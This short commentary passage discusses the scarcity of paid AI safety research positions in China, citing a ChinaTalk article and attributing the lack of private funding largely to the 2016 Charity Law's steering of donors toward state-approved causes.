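The number of AI safety researchers in China may understate how many people there are worried about AI risk. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time but could find hardly any paid positions outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, yet almost no private money supports independent safety work. ChinaTalk attributes this largely to the rules on philanthropy. The 2016 Charity Law places charity under the Party's leadership and steers donors towards state-approved causes such as schools and poverty relief. These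 are one writer's impressions and may not be typical.
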